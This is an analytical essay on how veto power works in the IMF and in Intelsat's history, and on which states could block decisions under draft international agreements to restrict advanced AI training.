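Unlike the Antarctic consultative parties, the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have very unequal votes. The most important decisions require 85 percent of the votes, and the United States, with about 16.5 percent, is the only member that can block them alone. The Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement of 1944, does not give the United States this veto by name. Even the rule on where to put the headquarters refers only to the member with the largest quota.

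### How quotas become votes

Every member has a quota, which the Fund expresses in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit of account based on five major currencies. According to the Fund's latest principles for reform (IMF, 2026), a member's quota sets how much it must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, determines its share when the Fund issues new SDRs, and supplies most of its votes.

A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 percent of the total. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Its quota accounts for 3,007 votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. The United States gets 829,942 votes from its quota of 82,994.2 million SDRs, and its 1,452 basic votes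 add almost nothing to that.

Basic votes are the same for every member, so they raise the voting shares of small members and lower those of large ones. The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 percent of all votes in 1944. That share fell to about 2 percent as quotas grew. An amendment that took effect in 2011 set basic votes at a fixed percentage of total votes.

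The table shows the resulting difference between quota shares and voting shares. The quota shares of Japan, China, Germany and India come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the voting shares follow from the rule above.

| Member | Share of quotas (percent) | Share of votes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.14 |
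| China | 6.40 | 6.08 |
| Germany | 5.59 | 5.31 |
| India | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| Ethiopia | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Writers on the Fund often confuse a member's quota share with its voting share. This matters because the Fund counts votes for some decisions and quotas for others.

### What the United States can and cannot block

Unless the Articles say otherwise, the Fund decides by a majority of the votes cast. The higher thresholds are measured against total voting power, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

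| Majority required | Examples | Share that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | Approving loans, choosing the managing director | Half |
| 70 percent of all votes | Setting the interest rate for borrowers, suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30 percent |
| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas, issuing SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member | More than 15 percent |
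| 85 percent of all votes and three fifths of members | Amending the Articles | More than 15 percent |

The United States has a veto only over the decisions in the last two rows. It cannot legally block a loan by itself, although lending is the Fund's main business. Loans are approved by the 25 directors on the Executive Board, most of whom represent a group of countries and cast all of its votes together. The directors rarely hold a formal vote, and American objections carry a lot of weight in their discussions.

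Other members can block an 85 percent decision if together they have more than 15 percent of the votes. Japan, Germany and France have about 15.5 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the five original members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, have about 14.2 percent. BRICS passed 15 percent when it expanded, and its ten members after Indonesia joined in 2025 have nearly 17 percent. But they would all have to vote together, and India and China in particular often disagree.

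An amendment binds all members once enough of them have accepted it, but three provisions can change only if every member agrees, so each member has the same veto over them as the United States has. These provisions are the right to leave the Fund, the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent, and a rule on fixed exchange rates that has little practical importance today.

### How the veto could disappear

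Suppose every other member's quota rose by half and the American quota stayed the same. Quotas now total about 476.4 billion SDRs, of which the United States has 83.0 billion and the others 393.4 billion. The others' quotas would rise to 590.1 billion and the total to 673.1 billion. The American share of quotas would fall from 17.4 to 12.3 percent. With basic votes included, the American share of votes would fall from 16.5 to about 11.7 percent, and the United States could no longer block an 85 percent decision.

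The other members cannot change quotas without American consent, because any change needs 85 percent of the votes. The Fund has a formula for what each quota should be, but it only guides negotiations, so a member's votes do not rise automatically when its economy grows.

The United States could also lose its veto by accident, because American law requires the government to get approval from Congress before accepting a larger quota. If the United States voted for a general increase and Congress then failed to approve the American part, the other members could pay in their new quotas and take the American share below 15 percent. The Fund's governors have prevented this by delaying the increase for everyone until enough members have consented, under conditions that cannot be met without the United States.

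### Thresholds that rose as the American share fell

When the Fund was founded, the United States had about a third of the votes, and amendments needed 80 percent. The United States could therefore lose a large part of its share and still block an amendment.

The 85 percent threshold first served European governments. When the members created SDRs in 1969, the six countries of the European Economic Community wanted a say over how many the Fund issued. Together they had roughly 16 or 17 percent of the votes, so an 85 percent threshold gave them a veto. In the late 1970s, a round of quota increases brought the American share down to just under 20 percent, too little to block an amendment to the Articles under the existing 80 percent threshold. The amendment that took effect in 1978 raised that threshold to 85 percent, so the United States kept its veto.

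The World Bank made the same change a decade later. Japan wanted a larger shareholding in the Bank's main lending arm, which would take the American share below 20 percent. The United States agreed in return for a higher threshold, and from February 1989 an amendment to the lending arm's founding agreement needed 85 percent of the votes instead of 80. The American share there is now just under 16 percent, less than one percentage point above the 15 percent it must exceed to block an amendment. The rule covers only amendments. The Bank can increase its capital with a three-quarters majority, so the United States cannot block an increase alone.

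On both occasions the United States accepted a smaller share, which gave other members more votes, and in return they accepted a higher threshold, which preserved its veto. This was a reasonable bargain for Japan, which wanted the standing and influence of a larger share, but it has limited what later reductions in the American share can achieve. The United States needs just over 15.8 percent of the Fund's quotas to have more than 15 percent of the votes, so it could still give up about one and a half percentage points and keep its veto. To go further, it would have to ask for a higher threshold again or give up the veto, and every increase in the threshold makes it easier for other groups to block decisions.

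### The 2010 reform: five years of waiting for Congress

In December 2010 the Fund's governors agreed to double quotas and to move more than six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies. China would go from the sixth-largest quota to the third-largest. An accompanying amendment would end the right of the five largest members to appoint their own Executive Board directors, so that all directors would be elected. The governors hoped to complete these changes by October 2012.

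The quota increases needed consent from members with 70 percent of quotas, a threshold the other members could reach without the United States. But the governors had also made the increases conditional on the amendment, which members with 85 percent of the votes had to accept. By early 2015, members with about 77 percent of the votes had accepted it.

The Obama administration supported the reform, which it had helped negotiate and which reduced the American voting share by only about a fifth of a percentage point. It first asked Congress to approve the reform in 2013, and Congress declined several times. Opponents objected to the cost and to the Fund's large loans to European governments. Congress approved the reform in a December 2015 spending law, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

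In return, Congress also obtained a change to the Fund's lending rules. In 2010 the Fund had given itself an exemption that let it lend very large sums to a country with doubtful debts if a default might spread to other countries, as it had done for Greece. The law required the American government to press for the exemption's repeal, and the Executive Board repealed it in January 2016. This looks like hold-up, but the other members may not have given up much, because many economists also thought the exemption was a mistake.

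While Congress delayed, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened the same month the reform took effect. China has more than a quarter of that bank's votes, and major decisions need three quarters, so it can veto them, as the United States can at the Fund. Frustration over the delay is a common explanation for the new bank, but probably only one reason for it, because China also wanted to finance infrastructure abroad and had the money to do it.

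### The 2023 increase: a deadline that keeps moving

The governors approved another increase in December 2023, which would raise every quota by 50 percent and leave each member's share unchanged. Approval needed 85 percent of the votes, so the United States must have supported it. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented to their own increases. Lenders that account for 90 percent of the New Arrangements to Borrow, a separate set of credit lines, must also consent to a reduction in those lines.

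The IMF reports that by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, not including the United States. The other members that had yet to consent held about 9.8 percent, so even with all of them the total would have been only about 82.6 percent, short of the required 85 percent. Three of them, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, were unable to consent at that stage. The United States has this veto because of its share of quotas, and a second veto because it provides about 15.5 percent of the credit lines.

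If the governors had required only 70 percent of quotas and no consent from the lenders, the increase would have been in force by then. The quotas of 132 members would have risen while the American quota stayed the same, leaving the United States with about 12 percent of the votes and no veto. The 85 percent condition therefore protects the American veto when Congress delays, but it also makes all the other members wait for Congress.

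The first deadline for consent was in November 2024. Two weeks before it, 42 members with 36.65 percent of quotas had consented, and the Executive Board moved the deadline to 15 May 2025, according to the IMF. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records three further extensions: to 15 November 2025, to 15 May 2026 and, in a decision of 8 May 2026, to 15 November 2026. Each extension needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot make the increase lapse by waiting for the deadline to pass if the other members outvote it and extend again. They can keep the increase pending for years in this way, but they cannot complete it without United States consent.

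The Fund's ministerial committee asked for the remaining approvals "with no further delay" in its October 2025 statement (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2025) and again in its April 2026 statement (IMF, 2026).

The delay has done little immediate damage because the Fund is also borrowing from individual governments and central banks, and it says it has enough money. By October 2025, 36 of these lenders had agreed to extend their loans until the quota increase takes effect, but 29 of them set a limit of 31 December 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the Fund will have to ask for another extension or manage with less money. A majority of the Board cannot extend the loans without the lenders' agreement.

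### The position in Congress

The Trump administration has asked Congress to approve the increase. According to the Center for Global Development, the House Appropriations Committee left the necessary wording out of its foreign affairs spending bill. The committee approved the bill by 35 votes to 27 on 28 April 2026 (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 National Security, Department of State Appropriations Act* (2026)). The full House has since passed it, but the final text depends on negotiations with the Senate.

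In June 2026 Representative French Hill, who chairs the House committee that oversees the Fund, proposed attaching the approval to the annual defence bill instead. His proposal, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would let the United States accept 41,497.1 million SDRs of additional quota, provided that Congress also appropriated the money. For ten years it would also instruct American representatives to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR, unless the Treasury first reported that China met conditions on exchange rates and debt relief.

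Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, describe a more technical obstacle, a disagreement between the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office about how much the American contribution costs. The Treasury's estimate is low because the government receives a claim on the Fund in exchange for its money, but a higher estimate would take up room under the spending limits. Congress worked around the problem in 2015 and 2020, and Ranck and Smith expect it to do so again, probably with conditions attached.

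As of mid-October 2026, a month before the latest deadline, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still "working to secure congressional approval", according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The next opportunity is a new government spending law, the kind of law that carried the approval in 2015. IANS's *US Congress races against election clock* (2026) reports that current US government funding runs out on 11 December 2026. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to start again.

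### Renewing the New Arrangements to Borrow

The New Arrangements to Borrow, or NAB, are credit lines that 40 governments and central banks promise to the Fund for a fixed term, in case quotas run short. They lapse at the end of the term unless the Fund renews them, so renewal is a true extension, like the one the 1995 conference gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, repeatedly postponing the quota deadline only gives members more time to carry out a decision they have already made.

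No single lender can prevent renewal, which the Executive Board decides by an ordinary majority at least twelve months before the term ends. A lender that does not want to continue must give notice at least six months before the end; otherwise it remains bound for the new term. The term that began in 2021 was due to end in December 2025, but the credit lines were still in place in May 2026, when the Board was still collecting consents to reduce them.

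This rule works because each credit line is useful without the others. If the United States left, the Fund would lose about 15.5 percent of the money but could still borrow the rest. Renewal by majority vote would give less protection in a treaty whose limits depend on a particular state staying in.

The lenders kept more control over decisions during the term. The Fund can draw on the credit lines only if the Board decides to and lenders with 85 percent of the total credit agree. Most changes to the terms need the same 85 percent. The United States can block both kinds of decision. So can Japan, which provides 18.39 percent of the credit, but its 6.47 percent of quotas is too small a share to block amendments to the Articles.

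### The argument over the American veto

Supporters of the veto argue that it keeps the largest contributor in the Fund. Any member can leave by giving written notice. If the United States left, the Fund would lose a sixth of its quotas, and no remaining member could block an 85 percent decision alone. Congress is also more likely to approve money for an institution whose rules cannot change without American consent. Departure is conceivable, since the Trump administration reviewed American membership of international organisations in 2025 and left several. The United States stayed in the Fund, and in his October statement Bessent called for a strong IMF but complained about its priorities and its directors' salaries.

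It is hard to tell how much the veto contributed to that decision. Without it, the United States would still have more than twice as many votes as any other member. The veto mainly prevents the other members from reducing the American share or rewriting the rules. It doesn't protect American money from bad loans, because the Board approves loans by a simple majority, and the United States doesn't need it to avoid having to pay more, because no member's quota can rise without that member's consent.

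Critics object that the shares no longer match the world economy. China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's at market exchange rates, but China's quota is slightly smaller. On recent data, the Fund's own formula would give China roughly 14 percent of quotas, more than double its present share. The formula gives half its weight to national output and also counts trade, exposure to economic shocks and currency reserves. It would give the United States about 15 percent, too low to keep the veto, even though the country produces about a quarter of world output. The United States could therefore argue that the formula undervalues it, and it has a strong interest in a new one.

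The members have agreed to work on a new formula but so far have adopted only principles. The Diriyah Guiding Principles of April 2026 call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members and "avoiding excessive change" in any one review. In *Statement*, the Saudi central bank governor, Al-Sayari, welcomed them as a historic step after nearly two decades of impasse, although the 2010 reform falls within that period. The principles do not settle the main disagreement. The IMF records that members differ on whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards. If "excessive change" rules out doubling a share in one review, China would need several reviews to catch up, and the Fund has to hold one only every five years.

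Bessent also said that future reviews should depend on whether the Fund needs more money, and that it has enough now. This condition could further delay a shift in shares, because members normally shift them by giving some quotas a larger increase than others. If total quotas do not grow, one member's share can rise only if another accepts a cut, and every member can refuse a cut to its own quota. Some American legislators also want more control over any gain for China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that a House committee considered in April 2026, would require the Treasury to report to Congress at least seven days before the Fund considers any proposal to increase China's voting power.

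A different proposal would leave the shares alone and lower the threshold. In 2009 a committee led by Trevor Manuel, then South Africa's finance minister, recommended reducing it from 85 percent to between 70 and 75 percent for the most important decisions. No member could then block such a decision alone, and the United States would need allies with at least another 8.5 percent of the votes. Lowering the threshold would require amending the Articles, which needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the votes.

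## Intelsat: a leading state that gave up its majority

Intelsat ran the first global satellite communications system. The United States gave up both its majority there and its power to block decisions alone, although the rules in force would have let it keep both indefinitely. At the IMF, by contrast, it accepted a smaller share of the votes in return for a higher voting threshold that protected its veto.

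Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of Western European governments founded it in 1964. Members shared the cost of the satellites, paid for the capacity they used and built their own ground stations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a similar body for developing advanced AI. The paper reports that the first satellite went up in April 1965 and that the system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

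In 1964, the United States was the only country outside the Soviet bloc that could launch satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. Congress had decided in 1962 that the United States would take part through a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT managed the whole system for Intelsat and cast the American votes.

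### The interim voting rules

The founders adopted interim terms, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the construction costs, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes on the governing committee. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, but also counted very long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American quota.

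| Member | Share of votes in 1964 (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

The committee tried to act unanimously and usually did. When it could not, ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, which COMSAT could provide alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and charges for use, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. For some decisions about the first satellites and basic global coverage, the margin fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed within sixty days.

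| Decision | Votes needed | Partners' votes the United States needed | Partners' votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of those cast | None | Could not block |
| Fourteen listed kinds | 73.5 | 12.5 | More than 26.5 |
| Some of these, after sixty days | 69.5 | 8.5 | More than 30.5 |

Britain and France together could supply the 12.5 votes, but France and West Germany, with 12.2, could not. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. The Europeans had 30.5 votes and could block a listed decision if they all opposed it, but not if Britain, France or West Germany supported it. After sixty days even a united Europe could not block a decision, because the other three partners had exactly the 8.5 votes required. The United States had insisted on including those three in the negotiations as a counterweight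 to Europe, and the match was probably deliberate.

The other members could not act without the United States. Together they had only 39 votes, and the committee needed members with 69.5 votes present to hold a valid meeting.

New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but together they could take no more than 17 percent. The American share could therefore never fall below 83 percent of its original 61 percent, or about 50.6 percent, no matter how many countries joined or how much they used the system. New members also weakened Europe's power to block decisions, because once they held about 4.4 percent, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the required 12.5 votes without Europe.

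### Interim terms with no expiry date

European governments accepted these rules because they were supposed to be temporary. Forethought reports that all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in later talks. American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

The agreement set a timetable for replacing itself. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and the members had to try to bring a new agreement into force by 1 January 1970. The parties started negotiating on time, as the timetable required, but failing to finish would change nothing, because under Article XV the interim terms remained in effect until a new agreement replaced them.

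This default favoured the United States, which would keep its majority, and COMSAT, which would remain manager. A government that disliked the interim terms could leave on three months' notice, but it had no other satellite system to join. If the terms had been due to expire in 1970, the Europeans could have threatened to let them lapse, and the United States would have had more reason to settle quickly. But all the members would have risked losing the legal basis for a system that was already carrying their calls.

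The agreement did not specify how its successor would take effect, as COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) pointed out just before the talks began. State Department officials had already worked on the problem in *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), a collection of internal position papers. Doyle and Miller warned that a unanimity rule would let a single member block the new terms. They suggested requiring acceptance by two thirds of the members and fairly compensating any member that chose not to continue for its investment. They also advised giving each government one vote at the conference, because the partners would resent weighted voting and see it as proof that the United States meant to dominate.

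The United States therefore had one vote among about 70 members on the text, but it had much more power over entry into force. Article XX of the new agreement (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981) required ratification by two thirds of the interim members, including states that held two thirds of the old quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could keep the agreement from entering into force by not ratifying it.

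### Trading the veto

In October 1967 the United States proposed that votes be proportional to each country's use of the system and that important decisions require two thirds of the votes. This would have given it a veto as long as it accounted for more than a third of use, which officials expected it to do for at least three to five years. It later offered to limit any country to 50 percent of the votes.

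European governments went further in October 1968, demanding that the largest one, two or three investors should not be able to "prevent or impose a decision" by weight of votes. Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not obtain a permanent veto. They considered what it might get in return for giving the veto up, such as an assurance that COMSAT would stay on as manager for some years. This was a mild form of hold-up, since the United States would be asking for something in return for a change that it had promised in 1964 to negotiate.

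They also looked for the way to give it up that would lose the United States the least influence. They preferred a rule that no two members could block a decision over a cut in American votes, because the United States could almost certainly find at least two others that would not want to overrule it on anything important.

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Leonard Marks, who first led the American delegation, thought one meeting would be enough. The negotiations took 27 months, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn, who eventually succeeded Marks, recalled France as the most difficult partner and credited Japan and Australia with the compromise package that broke the deadlock in 1970. The delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, and the new agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years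 after the target date.

### What the United States gave up

Under the 1971 agreement, a Board of Governors with weighted votes ran the system. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- with the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes
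- with the support of all the governors except three, however few votes they held.

Suppose there were 20 governors and the American one had 40 percent of the votes. The American governor could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but 17 governors could still pass the decision by the second route, so the United States would need three others to block it. To pass a decision, it would need at least three others who together held a further 26.7 percent of the votes. No three governors could prevent or impose a decision, which is almost exactly what the Europeans had demanded in 1968.

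Losing the majority mattered because COMSAT could no longer carry even ordinary decisions alone. Losing the veto probably mattered less. The United States now needed three allies to block a decision, one more than Doyle and Miller had expected it to find easily, but most of the large investors on the board were friendly governments.

The United States also lost its veto over changes to the treaty. An Assembly in which each state had one vote could adopt an amendment by two thirds of those voting. The amendment then needed ratification either by two thirds of the members, including states that held two thirds of the investment, or by 85 percent of the members regardless of investment. With the 79 members of 1971, the second route required 68 ratifications, so the United States would have needed eleven other states to join it in refusing. Once in force, an amendment bound every member. It failed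 if it did not take effect within eighteen months, so governments could not leave it pending for decades, as they have done with the ILO amendment of 1986. According to Washburn, nobody had proposed any amendment by 1985.

### What it received, and why it agreed

COMSAT kept a six-year contract to manage the system's technical operations until 1979. After that, Intelsat had to contract out this work as far as practicable. This resembles the trade that Doyle and Miller had considered, although COMSAT had to accept supervision by the new Board. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington.

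The new Assembly also turned out to be weak. Doyle and Miller had advised giving it "anything we can to enhance its prestige" but leaving the main decisions to the Board, and the final agreement largely did this.

Regional satellites were harder to settle because the United States wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted the option of their own. Under the compromise in Article XIV, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would judge whether the system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly could only make recommendations, but the United States could enforce them because Europe still depended on American rockets. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* (January 1971), U. Alexis Johnson told COMSAT's president that the United States would promise in advance to launch only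 those regional satellites that two thirds of the Assembly had approved. He saw only the "remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States was opposed.

These gains only partly explain why the United States gave up terms that guaranteed it a majority. Its forecasts of how much each country would use the system probably mattered most. Washburn recalled that COMSAT expected American use to grow more slowly than all other countries' combined use, and that it had this in mind when it compromised. The American share of use fell from above half during the talks to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s. The cap therefore limited the American vote for only a few years. After that, the rule tying votes to use reduced the American vote much further and, as officials had foreseen, took away the blocking share that the United States would have had under its own 1967 proposal.

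The United States had already used its majority to make the decisions it cared about most. In the 1960s it wanted a system that served poorer countries as well as the busy Atlantic routes, partly to win influence in those countries before the Soviet Union did. By the time the conference opened, Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite and was close to global coverage. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and early control.

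The United States also needed other countries to want to stay. An international call needs a ground station at each end, and an organisation that looked like an American company's property would have defeated the political purpose. The Nixon administration also wanted to please the Europeans so that they would help pay for the space programme after Apollo. COMSAT's interests were narrower. Washburn thought that its chairman, James McCormick, saw the outcome as a loss for the company, although its chief negotiator never suggested that COMSAT could not live with the terms.

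A leader may agree to weaker voting rights if it expects its lead to shrink, has already secured the early decisions and values its partners' participation. All three conditions held in 1971. A state that expected its lead to grow would have had good reason to keep the interim terms, and nothing in those terms could have forced it to give them up.

The agreement also left the United States free to act alone. The White House's *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (1984) cleared the way for separate American systems to compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the Assembly found that these systems would do significant harm, because Article XIV provided for no sanctions. Competition from such systems and from undersea cables grew, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

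### The limits of the comparison

Intelsat sold a service, so its members could measure each country's use, allocate votes in proportion to that use, and repay the investment of any member that left. In an agreement that restricts a dangerous technology, allocating votes this way would give the most power to the states with the most activity to restrict. Repaying a state that left also would not protect the remaining members from what it did next.

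Losing a vote at Intelsat might cost COMSAT money, but it could not expose the United States to attack. The 1971 agreement exempted satellites used solely for national security, and the country had its own defence system.

The United States most needed the consent of its allies. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* offered members free channels on Soviet satellites until the end of 1973, but the organisation remained small, and by 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites without being a member. Intelsat could work well without the Soviet Union because a Soviet satellite did not make an American one less useful. A limit on weapons or advanced AI would give much less protection if the leading state's main rival stayed outside.

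## Draft AI agreements that give the United States or China a veto

Two research groups have written draft agreements on advanced AI that are detailed enough to show which countries could block which decisions. The first, from November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence and give the United States and China a veto each. The second, from January 2026, would have a group of countries build advanced AI together in a body modelled on Intelsat. The United States would be the only country able to block that body's main decisions on its own.

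### A ban governed by two states

The first draft agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.

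The draft restricts training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and measures them in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit some 2025 models already exceeded, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under inspection. They would also keep any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors in a monitored facility.

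An Executive Council governs the agreement, and the United States and China are its first two members under Article III. The Council decides policy, orders short-notice inspections, sets a budget that its members pay, and appoints the Director-General of a technical body that runs the monitoring. It takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, so each of the two governments can veto them, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions.

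Scher and colleagues chose these two states because most leading AI development happens there. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrict the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the Council might admit other powerful states, but they wanted to limit the number whose consent a change would need. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of only these two states.

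The draft sets no criterion for a seat, unlike the IAEA's statute, which reserves some board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A third state could join only if both members agreed, because a change to the governance structure counts as an amendment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

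Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and they can attend a review conference every three years. They neither vote on amendments nor ratify them. If 150 states joined, the Council's two members could rewrite the obligations of the other 148. By contrast, an amendment to the UN Charter must be ratified by the five permanent members of the Security Council and at least 124 other states. Scher and colleagues write that revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV requires only the Council's agreement.

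The agreement has no end date. As in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under that treaty. During that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence. Most parties would therefore have no vote on an amendment and no easy way to avoid one.

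These terms might bind a Council member less firmly. A departing state that does not destroy its chips must place them under control that the Council approves, and neither Article III nor Article XV suspends a departing member's veto during the notice period. The member could therefore block every arrangement for its own chips. The two articles also leave open who would govern after it left. Read literally, they would make the remaining state the whole Council. Scher and colleagues mention tougher safeguards that they left out, such as switches that each of the two states could use to permanently disable the other's chips.

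### What one refusal does

A veto has different effects in different parts of the draft, because the default outcome varies.

| Decision | Outcome if the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|
| Amending the text, in either direction | The text stays as it is |
| Keeping an emergency change beyond thirty days | The earlier rule returns |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | No inspection |
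| Approving a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | No training |
| Exempting a safe use from the 10²⁴ limit | No exemption |

Either Council member, the United States or China, can use its veto to prevent a short-notice inspection of its own territory. It can probably also prevent a finding that it has broken the agreement, although the draft does not define which decisions are "proactive". The other member would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, and the technical body must give those services everything it learns. The veto would not stop the other member from acting against the suspected violator, because the Council reviews such actions only afterwards.

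For training runs, refusing consent makes the rules stricter. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run in the monitored range in writing, wherever it takes place, so a British laboratory would need the consent of two foreign governments. The provision lists no grounds for refusal. Either state could therefore lower the effective limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, without any amendment, by refusing all such runs. It could also refuse only its rival's runs until the rival made a concession on another issue, but the rival could do the same.

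### The thirty-day rule

Only one provision requires an extension. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size at which a chip cluster must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto approval.

Suppose researchers discover how to train a model with a tenth of the computation, so that a run of 10²³ FLOP can produce what used to take 10²⁴. On 1 March the Director-General responds by lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The United States wants to keep the lower limit, but China is planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and does not agree. The limit therefore returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March, without China having to propose anything, persuade another government or vote no. The United States could end a tightening that China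 wanted in the same way.

In this example the United States has another defence, because its inspectors can refuse to approve the Chinese run. But only runs above 10²² FLOP need approval. If the Director-General had lowered the monitoring threshold itself to 10²¹, or required monitoring for clusters of four processors instead of sixteen, a veto would again exempt the smaller runs or clusters from monitoring.

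The emergency provision does not specify whether the Director-General could impose the same change again on the thirty-first day. If the Director-General could, a limit could stay in force for a while despite one member's opposition, but that member could presumably use its separate veto over the technical body to stop the limit from being reimposed.

Routine changes may be easier to make than emergency ones. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to the Council's veto. If the second wording governs, a routine tightening would stand unless a member openly vetoed it. Changes to some annexes of the Antarctic environmental protocol work the same way.

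If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the draft and accompanied a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It also limited emergency changes to thirty days, but no single state could end them. Its Council had fifteen members, the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, with one vote each. If they could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting could confirm the change. That meant eight votes if all fifteen members voted, or six with the minimum attendance of ten, so the United States and China could both be outvoted.

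The earlier version was stricter about amendments. Every party had to accept an amendment, although 90 days without an objection counted as acceptance if the Council had recommended it. An agreement with 150 parties would therefore have had 150 vetoes. Scher and colleagues reduced the number of vetoes over amendments to two and raised the number over emergency changes from none to two. The earlier version also let a monitored training run go ahead if the agency had not responded within thirty days, unless the agency had asked for more time, whereas the later one requires written consent from both inspectors.

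### Does consensus keep the limits strict?

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes their agreement resilient to "short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". This holds when only one of the two governments is under pressure. If a new American president wanted a higher limit on training, China could block the change.

The argument fails if both governments want to relax the rules at once, for instance because their AI industries are lobbying them or both are in recession. The two could then raise the limit without any other party's consent. Under the earlier version, with all fifteen Council members voting, they would have needed six more votes, but any eight members could have raised the limit even if the United States or China objected. The newer draft therefore protects the limits better when only one of the two governments wants to relax them, and less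 well when both do.

A limit can also weaken without anyone changing it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. To keep pace, the threshold for monitoring clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100 processors to about five after one year and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

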